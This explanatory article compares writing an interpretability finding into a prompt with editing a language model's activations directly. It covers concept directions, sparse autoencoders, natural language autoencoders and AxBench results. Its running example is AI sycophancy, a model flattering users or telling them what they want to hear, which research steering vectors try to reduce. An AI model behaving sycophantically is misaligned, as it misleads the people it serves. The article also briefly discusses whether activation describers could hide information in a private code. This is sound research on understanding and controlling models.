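# Acting on interpretability findings: writing the concept into the prompt or editing activations directly

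## What are the two ways of acting on an interpretability finding?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes between its input and its output. In a large language model, which is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, researchers can sometimes identify a pattern in the internal numbers that goes with a concept, such as flattery or refusing a request. A developer who wants less flattery can then put the concept into words and add an instruction to the model's input, which is called prompt steering, or change the internal numbers directly while the model runs, which is called an activation edit.

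*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls interpretability work actionable if its insights lead people to make decisions that they would not have made otherwise, toward some goal outside interpretability. The paper grades such work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well anyone has tested that the action helps. Both routes can qualify, since the paper's examples of actions include choosing what goes into a model's input and shifting its activations. But a developer could read about the flattery pattern and write an instruction that reduces flattery without affecting the pattern. The central question in comparing the two routes, which the definition leaves open, is whether an instruction changes the internal mechanism that the finding identified or produces similar behaviour in another way.

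### From text to activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. *On representation steering* (Zhengxuan Wu, 2025) uses the example of a typical model with seven billion parameters, in which each activation has 4,096 numbers.

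Each layer adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream, without overwriting what is already there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the residual stream to a shared memory that every layer can read from and write to. Parts of each layer, called attention heads, also copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, which is how an instruction at the top of a prompt can influence everything after it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

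Most work on locating concepts rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the hypothesis that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in the space of activations. For example, sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not they are right. The more sycophantic a text is, the further its activations would lie along the concept direction for sycophancy. A companion hypothesis, superposition, holds that models fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

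### How researchers find a direction

The simplest method subtracts one average from another. Researchers collect activations on text that shows the concept (h⁺) and on text that does not (h⁻), and compute

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this for sycophancy with multiple-choice questions. They ran the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer appended and once with the other letter, and averaged the differences in activations at the letter's position. The question is the same in both runs, so most of its content cancels out. They also found that the activations always separate by whether the letter was A or B. If A were usually the sycophantic answer in the dataset, the direction would partly encode the letter A.

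A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that takes the dot product of an activation with a learned vector w and converts the result to a probability. Training adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels, and w can then serve as the concept direction. Sawant and Krejčí stress that a probe can detect information in an activation without showing that the model uses it.

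The third tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), needs no concept chosen in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its two halves compute

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Here fᵢ(h) is how active feature i is, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, eᵢ is the vector that detects the feature, dᵢ is the direction the feature contributes, bᵢ and b are learned constants, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the features, so that few features are active at once. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving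 up to 35% unexplained.

A feature starts as a number in a list, with no description of what it is about. Usually another language model writes a short feature label based on the text on which the feature is most active. Templeton and colleagues liken this label to a "variable name".

An SAE can also reduce the number of examples needed to steer a model. For seven concepts, Templeton and colleagues built difference-of-means vectors from only one or two examples and compared them with the matching SAE features. The vectors steered about as well as the features in two cases and failed in the other five. However, the researchers had picked cases where the feature already worked, and they expect that vectors built from more data may do as well.

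### The activation route

The most common edit is addition:

h′ = h + αv

The developer chooses the steering strength α. If v points toward sycophancy, a positive α should produce more of it and a negative α less. Implementations differ in where they add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it only at tokens after the user's prompt, while Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, add it at every token. Kelkar and colleagues also scale v to length one first, as does the baseline in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026), so that α is the distance the activation moves.

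Nulling, also called directional ablation, subtracts whatever component the activation has along the direction. With v of length one, the formula is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

An example with two numbers per activation shows the difference. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. A token with activation (2, 1) has a component along v of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. A second token, with activation (1, −0.5), has a component of 0.2. The table shows the results of addition with α = −3 and of nulling, each applied separately to the original activations.

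| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (2, 1) | (1, −0.5) |
| Component along v | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Activation after addition | (0.2, −1.4) | (−0.8, −2.9) |
| Component after addition | −1.0 | −2.8 |
| Activation after nulling | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.88, −0.66) |
| Component after nulling | 0 | 0 |

Addition moves both tokens by the same amount, so the second token, where the concept was barely present, ends up far on the negative side. Nulling sets each token's component along v to zero. Neither edit changes the part of the activation at right angles to v. But in a real model, the directions of other concepts are only nearly at right angles to v, so a concept whose direction has a cosine of 0.1 with v would shift by −0.3 under the same addition.

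Zero is also not necessarily a neutral value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that a zeroed activation is not guaranteed to be meaningful, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after the edit.

With an SAE, the developer sets a feature to a fixed value c. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, change the one feature in the reconstruction, and put the error back untouched. The algebra reduces to

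h′ = h + (c − fᵢ(h)) dᵢ

This edit adds a multiple of dᵢ that depends on the token. If the feature's value is 2 and the developer sets it to 10, the edit adds 8dᵢ; if the value is 0, it adds 10dᵢ. Templeton and colleagues measure c in multiples of the highest value the feature reached on the SAE's training data. They usually had to set c beyond the range seen in that data to get interesting results, but at about 100 times the maximum the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

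### The prompt route

The prompt route leads from a finding, which is a direction or a feature, to the model's behaviour in several steps. Someone first labels the finding in words, making it a verbalized finding. The same person or someone else then turns the label into an instruction. The model processes the instruction's tokens like any others, computing activations for them, and attention carries information from those activations to the tokens of the reply.

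Nobody sets the component along v at any point in this chain, so it may fall as the instruction's author hopes, stay where it was, or rise. With an edit, the developer can calculate the size of the change at the chosen layer and has to find out only what happens downstream, whereas with a prompt, the developer has to find out both the size of the change and its downstream effects.

The two methods also differ in how a developer adjusts their strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) note in *Activation Addition* that a developer can vary the strength of an added vector continuously, while prompts are discrete, so someone has to reword a prompt to strengthen its effect.

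### Origins

Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023. Their method combined the two routes, because it edited activations using a vector made from prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the forward pass on an unrelated prompt. Earlier work on image generators had shifted internal variables in a similar way to produce smiles in images. Later in 2023, Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs.

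Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they set it to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic made an edited model available to the public for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), described the edit as "a precise, surgical change", in contrast to a system prompt (text that a developer places ahead of the user's message). The edit acted on a precise part of the network, but its effect was broad, since the bridge turned up in replies to most questions.

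The prompt version of the same demonstration takes one line, such as Wu's example in *On representation steering*, "when answering, always mention golden gate bridge". In 2025 Wu and colleagues found that prompting beat every activation method they tested at bringing a concept into a model's replies. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this result for SAEs.

### One sycophancy direction, both ways

Suppose a developer has the sycophancy vector from Panickssery and colleagues and wants a model to agree less readily. To edit activations directly, the developer picks a layer and a strength. Panickssery and colleagues used layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and told the model that people should eat only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when they multiplied the vector by 2, and said it could not recommend such a diet when they multiplied it by −2.

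An edit to the activations can be too strong. Panickssery and colleagues found that text quality fell at larger multipliers, and one of the strongest edits Kelkar and colleagues tried made Qwen 3 32B repeat "the truth that is the truth" in a loop. A vector may also work in only one direction. On multiple-choice questions, subtracting the sycophancy vector from Llama 2 13B Chat's activations reduced sycophancy as intended, but adding it, which was meant to increase sycophancy, also reduced it slightly.

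An edit can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the finding. Kelkar and colleagues took vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which other researchers had extracted without sycophancy data, and compared them with a vector built specifically for sycophancy. The role vectors were nearly at right angles to it, with absolute cosines below 0.17. Yet three of them averaged 68% of its effect on Gemma 2 27B and 98% on Qwen 3 32B. On Qwen, even random vectors of the same length reduced sycophancy on average, so part of every vector's effect there may come simply from disturbing the model. Kelkar and colleagues add that different directions may still feed into the same mechanism later in the model. A drop in sycophancy after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the sycophancy direction was responsible.

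One way to act on a finding is to describe the concept in the prompt. *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, defines the sycophantic persona as one that emphasises praise and agreement and focuses on "telling users what they want to hear". A developer might turn that definition into the instruction "Do not tell users what they want to hear. If you disagree, say so."

An instruction can fail because the label it relies on is wrong, or covers more or less than the finding does. Panickssery and colleagues built their sycophancy direction from questions about politics and about language research, so it concerns agreement with opinions, whereas the definition of sycophancy puts praise first. Templeton and colleagues found separate features for sycophantic praise, sarcastic praise and a "yeah, me too" kind of empathy, and "sycophancy" could refer to any of them. An instruction against flattery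 might remove the compliments but leave the agreement.

The instruction can also overshoot and make the model contradict users who are right. Edits carry the same risk. Kelkar and colleagues checked for it with eight true and eight false claims. Qwen still gave the correct fact in all 16 cases when steered with the Skeptic or the Judge vector, though 16 is a small sample.

Finally, the instruction can work without changing the component along the sycophancy direction. For instance, the model might be relying on a general tendency to follow instructions about tone. Nobody could tell this from the replies alone.

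### Who can use each route

Prompt steering requires only the ability to send text, while editing activations requires access to the model's internals, which an ordinary text-only API does not provide. Turner and colleagues list this requirement among the limitations of their method. Anyone with suitable hardware can edit a model whose weights are public, such as Llama 2, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3, but only Anthropic could edit Claude 3 Sonnet. Orgad and colleagues see a tension here, because concern about the most powerful models motivates much of interpretability research, yet outsiders often cannot access the internals of those models.

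Instructions are also easier to reuse across models than vectors, because a vector is specific to one model and one layer. Kelkar and colleagues needed a strength ten times smaller on Qwen than on Gemma, and two of their other role vectors, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in both models only when they reversed the sign between them. An instruction derived from a finding about Gemma can be given to any model, though that model may not contain the mechanism that inspired it.

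Computational overhead is rarely a reason to choose one route over the other. *On representation steering* estimates that a 100-token instruction uses about 2.5% extra memory when the whole text is about 4,000 tokens long, and that a steering vector uses about 0.02%.

### Three standards of comparison

Whether the intended behaviour appears is the obvious test, but it cannot separate the two routes on the central question. Three further standards can.

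Faithfulness is how closely a description or intervention matches the internal mechanism it is supposed to concern. A description such as "sycophancy" is faithful if it correctly states what the direction responds to, and an instruction or edit is faithful if it acts through that direction. For an edit, Orgad and colleagues ask that changing the identified component produce the predicted change, leave unrelated behaviour intact, and explain the behaviour better than alternatives do. In practice, the last criterion means outperforming random vectors of the same size. For an instruction, the most direct evidence comes from a mediation test, in which the experimenter leaves the instruction in the prompt but holds the component along v at the value it had without the instruction. If sycophancy no longer drops, the instruction's effect passed through the direction. If it still drops, either the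 instruction had another path or the direction was only part of the mechanism.

An intervention is robust if it keeps working when conditions change, such as when users rephrase their questions or argue back, when a conversation grows long, or when someone attacks the safeguard. Evidence of robustness counts only if it comes from inputs that weren't used to choose the prompt's wording or the edit's strength. It should also include a coherence score, which is a judge's rating of whether the text is fluent and makes sense, because a model that only repeats one phrase would also stop being sycophantic.

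Ease of audit is how easily someone other than the developer can work out what the intervention is and what it does. Anyone who is shown an instruction can read it, but nobody can tell what a vector of 4,096 numbers means by looking at it. The vector does, however, have an exact, repeatable place in the computation, which the instruction lacks. A good test would give auditors a modified model, a stated level of access and a fixed amount of time, and count how often they correctly identify the intervention and its side effects.

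## How much of a finding survives being put into words?

Writing a finding into a prompt requires describing it in words, and the description contains much less information than the finding. A concept direction is a list of thousands of numbers, while its label may be a single word. The label can misstate what activates the feature, or get that right but omit how the feature affects the model's output. An activation edit avoids this loss by using the vector itself, but developers usually choose the vector by reading its label, so a wrong label can mislead them with either method.

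### Labels made from examples

To find the examples behind a feature label, researchers run the model over a large collection of text and record how active the feature is on each token. The labelling model then describes what the most strongly activating passages have in common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces the method to Bills and colleagues (2023), who used GPT-4 to label individual neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model.

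Bills and colleagues also tested their labels by giving a language model only the label and a text, having it guess the neuron's activation on each token, and correlating the guesses with the real values. Only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored 0.8 or higher. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to label than SAE features, but researchers label SAE features in essentially the same way.

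A label can fit the examples it was based on and still misdescribe what the feature responds to. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their labels. One feature was labeled as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. The feature responded to a much narrower topic, the Dart programming language. Another feature was labeled as third-person singular verbs, although it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. A developer who turned the second label into an instruction would be writing about grammar instead of the word that activates the feature.

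Some features also have several distinct triggers, and *SAGE* (2025) notes that a labelling model often misses this when it writes its description in a single pass. The paper proposes having a language model suggest several descriptions, test each one against the feature, and revise them.

The examples used to label a feature may be unrepresentative. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a method that generates texts to activate a feature instead of searching for existing ones. In a test on 512 features, the best of eight generated texts activated the feature in 89% of cases. In 31% of cases, it activated the feature more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens, so a label based on that corpus would be based on weaker examples.

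All of these checks are input-based: they test which texts activate the feature. Feldhus and Kopf contrast them with output-based tests, which amplify the feature and check whether the model's output shifts as the label predicts. They consider output-based tests the most rigorous. These are also the relevant tests for anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour.

### Correlation with a behaviour and influence on it

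Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when it occurs. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether editing such features also affects the behaviour. In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The researchers ranked features statistically by how closely their activity went with the model's answers on tasks of this kind. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability, while setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it to 0.403, even though this edit was only a quarter of the size. Guo and colleagues picked the example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider results are consistent with it.

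A toy case from the same paper shows how this can happen. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal on natural text, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first will predict the output perfectly, but editing the first will not change the output. Discovering this requires an edit, because the two numbers never differ on natural text.

To estimate what an edit will do, Guo and colleagues use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each number in the activation changes. The estimate is

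effect ≈ average of Δ · ∇F(h)

where Δ is the change the edit makes to the activation h, F is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇F is its gradient. They compared this estimate with the effect that a probe would imply, using four models and eleven tasks. For the features that the statistical method had selected, the estimated effect of a small edit was typically 2.8% to 4.6% of what the probe implied. When the researchers set single features to zero and the output changed, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. It read only the last token, so it predicted no effect for any feature that was inactive there.

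The gradient is reliable only for fairly small edits. At five times a feature's highest observed activation, the real effect differed from the gradient's estimate by more than half for most features. Templeton and colleagues used a larger edit, setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum. The tasks were also narrow, such as naming capitals or antonyms, and a broad behaviour like sycophancy may work differently.

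A developer who edits a feature that has no influence on the behaviour will see no change and can discard the finding. If the developer instead writes an instruction based on the feature's label, the behaviour may well change, since the model can follow the words whether or not the feature matters. The finding would then have contributed only a topic for the prompt.

### Do better labels mean better steering?

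If labels captured what features do, SAEs with more accurate labels should also steer better. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models with two to nine billion parameters and scored each SAE on interpretability and steering. For interpretability, a language model labelled features from examples, then used the labels to predict which new passages would activate each feature. For steering, they amplified features and had a judge rate whether the resulting text contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. They took the steering test from AxBench, a benchmark that uses feature labels as its target concepts.

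The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.298. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one therefore steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 features active per token, and there was no clear correlation among SAEs with 500 or more.

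Wang and colleagues then selected features by measuring how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence about the next token. Selecting features this way more than doubled the average steering score on all three models. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, the score rose from 0.133 to 0.328, which is still low on a scale from 0 to 2.

The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from this selection was −0.069, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. This does not follow, because they correlated interpretability with the gain, not the final score. If every SAE had improved by the same percentage, interpretability would not have correlated with the gain, but the more interpretable SAEs would still have tended to steer better. Their results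 do support the weaker conclusion that a good label is poor evidence that a feature will steer well, and that testing the feature's effect on the output is more informative.

### Natural language autoencoders

A newer family of methods gets the words from the activation itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two copies of the model they want to study. They train one copy, the verbalizer, to describe an activation in words, and the other, the reconstructor, to recover the activation from the description alone. If the reconstructor succeeds, the description must have contained much of the information in the activation.

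The verbalizer always gets the same prompt, with the activation replacing one token's embedding, the vector a model starts from when it processes a token. It then writes up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. A learned linear transformation converts the reconstructor's activation at the final token into the reconstruction.

Training has two stages. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from the middle of the model as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many text snippets and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, and they trained both copies on these descriptions. In the second stage, they trained the two copies together to minimise the loss

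L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, scaled to length one, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher when the reconstruction error is smaller.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / V

where V is the loss from always guessing the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than that guess, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The first stage typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the NLAs they evaluated, for three Claude models, reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. So 20% to 40% of the variance was still missing from the descriptions. Variance is only a rough guide to how much meaning is lost, however, since a concept that matters a great deal for behaviour may account for little of it.

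The two copies could have developed a private code, which would make the descriptions useless to a human reader. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially. A developer who wants to turn a description into an instruction would have to condense it in a similar way, and also generalise from it, because it concerns one token in one text.

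### Why the details are often false

NLA descriptions regularly contain details that are not in the text. When Claude Opus 4.6 processed a passage about Korean historical records, its NLA description named a source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, which the passage did not mention. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, shows another description that wrongly attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were correct more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable than claims that appeared once.

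*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. A judge model found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. Yet when a judge saw only the description and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten options, it was right 97% to 99% of the time. One source text gave the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The description correctly said that the text was about someone's real name, but the names it gave were invented, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

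These error rates may be somewhat too high as a measure of how badly the descriptions reflect the activations. The judge looked for support in the text up to that point, so it would also mark down a correct claim about what the model will write next.

The training objective accounts for the false details, because a wrong detail still earns a reward if it leads the reconstructor to roughly the right activation. The name of a Korean chronicle probably does that for a passage about Korean records. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation while describing it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000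 candidates 95.7% of the time, but he took this mostly as a sign that the round trip worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

The objective can also fail to reward a description that is true. Lek and colleagues show that the lowest possible error for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that z could stand for. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the error remains 2 and the verbalizer gains nothing from the description.

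It is unclear whether more training makes the false claims worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, whereas Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that false claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested what people could learn from the descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations. Performance on two of their tests (naming a technique the model might have used on a maths problem and dating a book excerpt) peaked early, then declined while reconstruction kept improving. They also added a short final training stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions more accurate, but using the same reward throughout training made them vague.

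Even if every claim in a description is true of the activation, later layers might not use the information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges descriptions claim by claim, and explicitly leaves whether later layers use the information out of its definition of faithfulness. Testing that requires changing the activation and seeing what happens.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by editing a description. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

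The researchers rewrote the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one to get a vector Δ. Finally, they added Δ to the model's activation at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The steering strength α is the length of the added vector relative to the activation, so at α = 0.5 the vector is half as long as the activation. At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in about equal numbers. The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some of the failures were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

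This is a hybrid of the two routes. As with a prompt, the developer specifies the change in words, but Opus 4.6's input stays the same. The reconstructor turns the edited description into a change in activations, applied as a vector of known size at a known layer and token. To get the same result by prompting, the developer would add something like "rhyme with mouse" to the input, and the model would have to work out what to do with the words. Turner and colleagues also made a steering vector from words, but they ran "Love" and "Hate" through the model as ordinary text, while the words in the NLA experiment describe one of the model's activations.

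The result is some evidence that the description captured a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", but the edited description contains both "mouse" and "house", so the vector may just have made those two words more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this with a second experiment. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, which increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did. The edit added no odd numbers to the description, so it is hard to explain the increase as a boost to particular words. However, the setup was fragile, and the original behaviour did not appear to replicate on the public API.

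The choice of layer may explain some of the failures. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description did not change Opus 4.6's behaviour. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme planning, and the same replacement consistently produced "mouse".

### Describing a direction without examples

An NLA describes everything in an activation, while a finding is often a single direction. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained models to describe the direction of an SAE feature without giving them any text that activates it. They give the model a fixed prompt asking for an explanation and add the feature's direction to the activations of some of the prompt's tokens. The layers after that point learn to produce the feature's label. They trained on up to 48,000 features with labels from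 Neuronpedia, which they had filtered for quality.

Their best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with the existing label for 52%, 56% and 81% of the features in three test sets. Before training, the same model agreed for less than 3%. Meng and colleagues point out that agreeing with the existing labels doesn't make the model accurate. The labels used in training and testing both came from strongly activating examples, so the model could score well by learning to repeat any mistakes those labels share.

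When the two descriptions disagree, the new one sometimes looks better. Neuronpedia labels one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer describes it as "forever", and the most active token was always the word "forever". An instruction to avoid the theme of permanence would cover far more than this feature does. But the researchers selected such cases by hand, so these examples do not show how often the new description is better.

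When Meng and colleagues subtracted directions instead of adding them, the description of a "lessons" feature changed to "lesson plan", which is not the opposite of lessons in any ordinary sense. If the new description is right, steering with a negative strength could push a model toward something other than less of the concept.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) combine labels with free-form descriptions. Their encoder reduces each token's activation to 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and a language model uses only these concepts to answer questions about the model under study. A reader can trace an answer back to a few concepts and check them, but the labels of those concepts again come from examples that activate them strongly.

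### Teaching the model a new word

The methods described so far start with a vector and look for words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) start with an invented word and train a vector for it. They add one new embedding to Gemma 3 4B and leave all its existing parameters unchanged. They append a request of the form "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, to each of 700 training questions, and adjust the embedding until the model gives the kind of answer they want, such as a flattering one. The trained vector enters the model through the prompt, although nobody could type it.

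Hewitt and colleagues then ask the model what the word means. Since the training data contained no definition, the model has to put into words something it has learned only as a vector. They collect a list of synonyms and, separately, the model's answers to a twelve-question questionnaire. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condenses the questionnaire answers into a single instruction.

To test an answer, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measure how much of the intended behaviour returns:

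score = (x − base) / (target − base)

Here x is the measured behaviour, base is the model's normal behaviour and target is the behaviour in the training data. A score of 100% means the prompt fully reproduces the target behaviour.

| Intended behaviour | New word | Condensed description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
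| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the condensed descriptions kept most of the control that the new words gave. Most of the loss was in a few behaviours, above all the frequent use of "like", where the description had less than a third of the new word's effect.

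The average may also overstate how good the descriptions are. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, but it specifies randomly selected words, misspellings and cut-off sentences. A judge would rate such replies as very wrong even if they didn't resemble the wrong answers in the training data. The model's answers to the questionnaire can also show the behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini sometimes relied on how often "like" appeared in the answers rather than on what the model reported about the word. The description would then be another label made from examples.

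A synonym can work for the model even if it means little to a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word that stood for single-sentence answers, and asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Conversely, "detailed" is a sensible synonym for a word that stands for long answers, but asking for a detailed answer made the replies slightly shorter.

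## Which route brings about the intended behaviour better?

In most direct comparisons, a prompt based on a feature label produces the intended behaviour better than an activation edit does, even though the prompt leaves out most of the information in the finding. A recent comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), weighed each method's effect on the target behaviour against its side effects. No activation method achieved a better trade-off than prompting on either of the two models tested. The size of prompting's advantage depends on the behaviour, and it can disappear for broad traits.

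### The AxBench test

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is the closest large test of the two routes. Its target concepts are SAE feature labels from Neuronpedia, so each prompt puts an interpretability finding into words. The features come from SAEs for two layers each of the open models Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels per layer, such as "Biographical information about a person" and "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

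For the prompt route, a language model read the label and wrote a prompt telling Gemma to bring the concept into its replies, even where it seemed out of place. For example, the prompt for "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" suggested that a question about the weather could lead to the joy of a sunny day.

For the activation route, Wu and colleagues added several kinds of vector to the activations. The SAE vector was the direction that the labelled feature contributes to the activation. The difference-of-means vector came from 144 example replies per concept, half written by GPT-4o-mini to express the concept and half Gemma's ordinary replies. A third vector, ReFT-r1, was trained on the same examples to detect the concept and, when added to the activations, to raise the probability of the replies that express it.

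The researchers then gave Gemma ten general instructions per concept. They tried the edits at 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept, and reported the scores on the other five.

### How AxBench scores a reply

A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gives each reply three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. They cover how well the reply incorporates the concept, how closely it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

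score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

Wu and colleagues give examples in which Gemma had to explain natural selection while expressing positive sentiments. The prompted reply compared natural selection to an artist chiselling a sculpture. It was rated 1 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and its score is the harmonic mean of these, 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. With the SAE edit, the reply described natural selection as "a resounding success" and as an event with attendees. Its ratings were 1, 1 and 2, so it scored 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2. Another edit turned the reply into gibberish that still touched on the concept. Ratings of 1, 0 and 0 would give an ordinary average of 0.33, but a harmonic mean of 0.

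This prevents a method from earning points by repeating words related to the concept, or by answering the question well and ignoring the concept.

### The original results

The table shows average scores for five methods. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, is included as a reference point.

| Model and layer | Prompt | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference of means | SAE feature |
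|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
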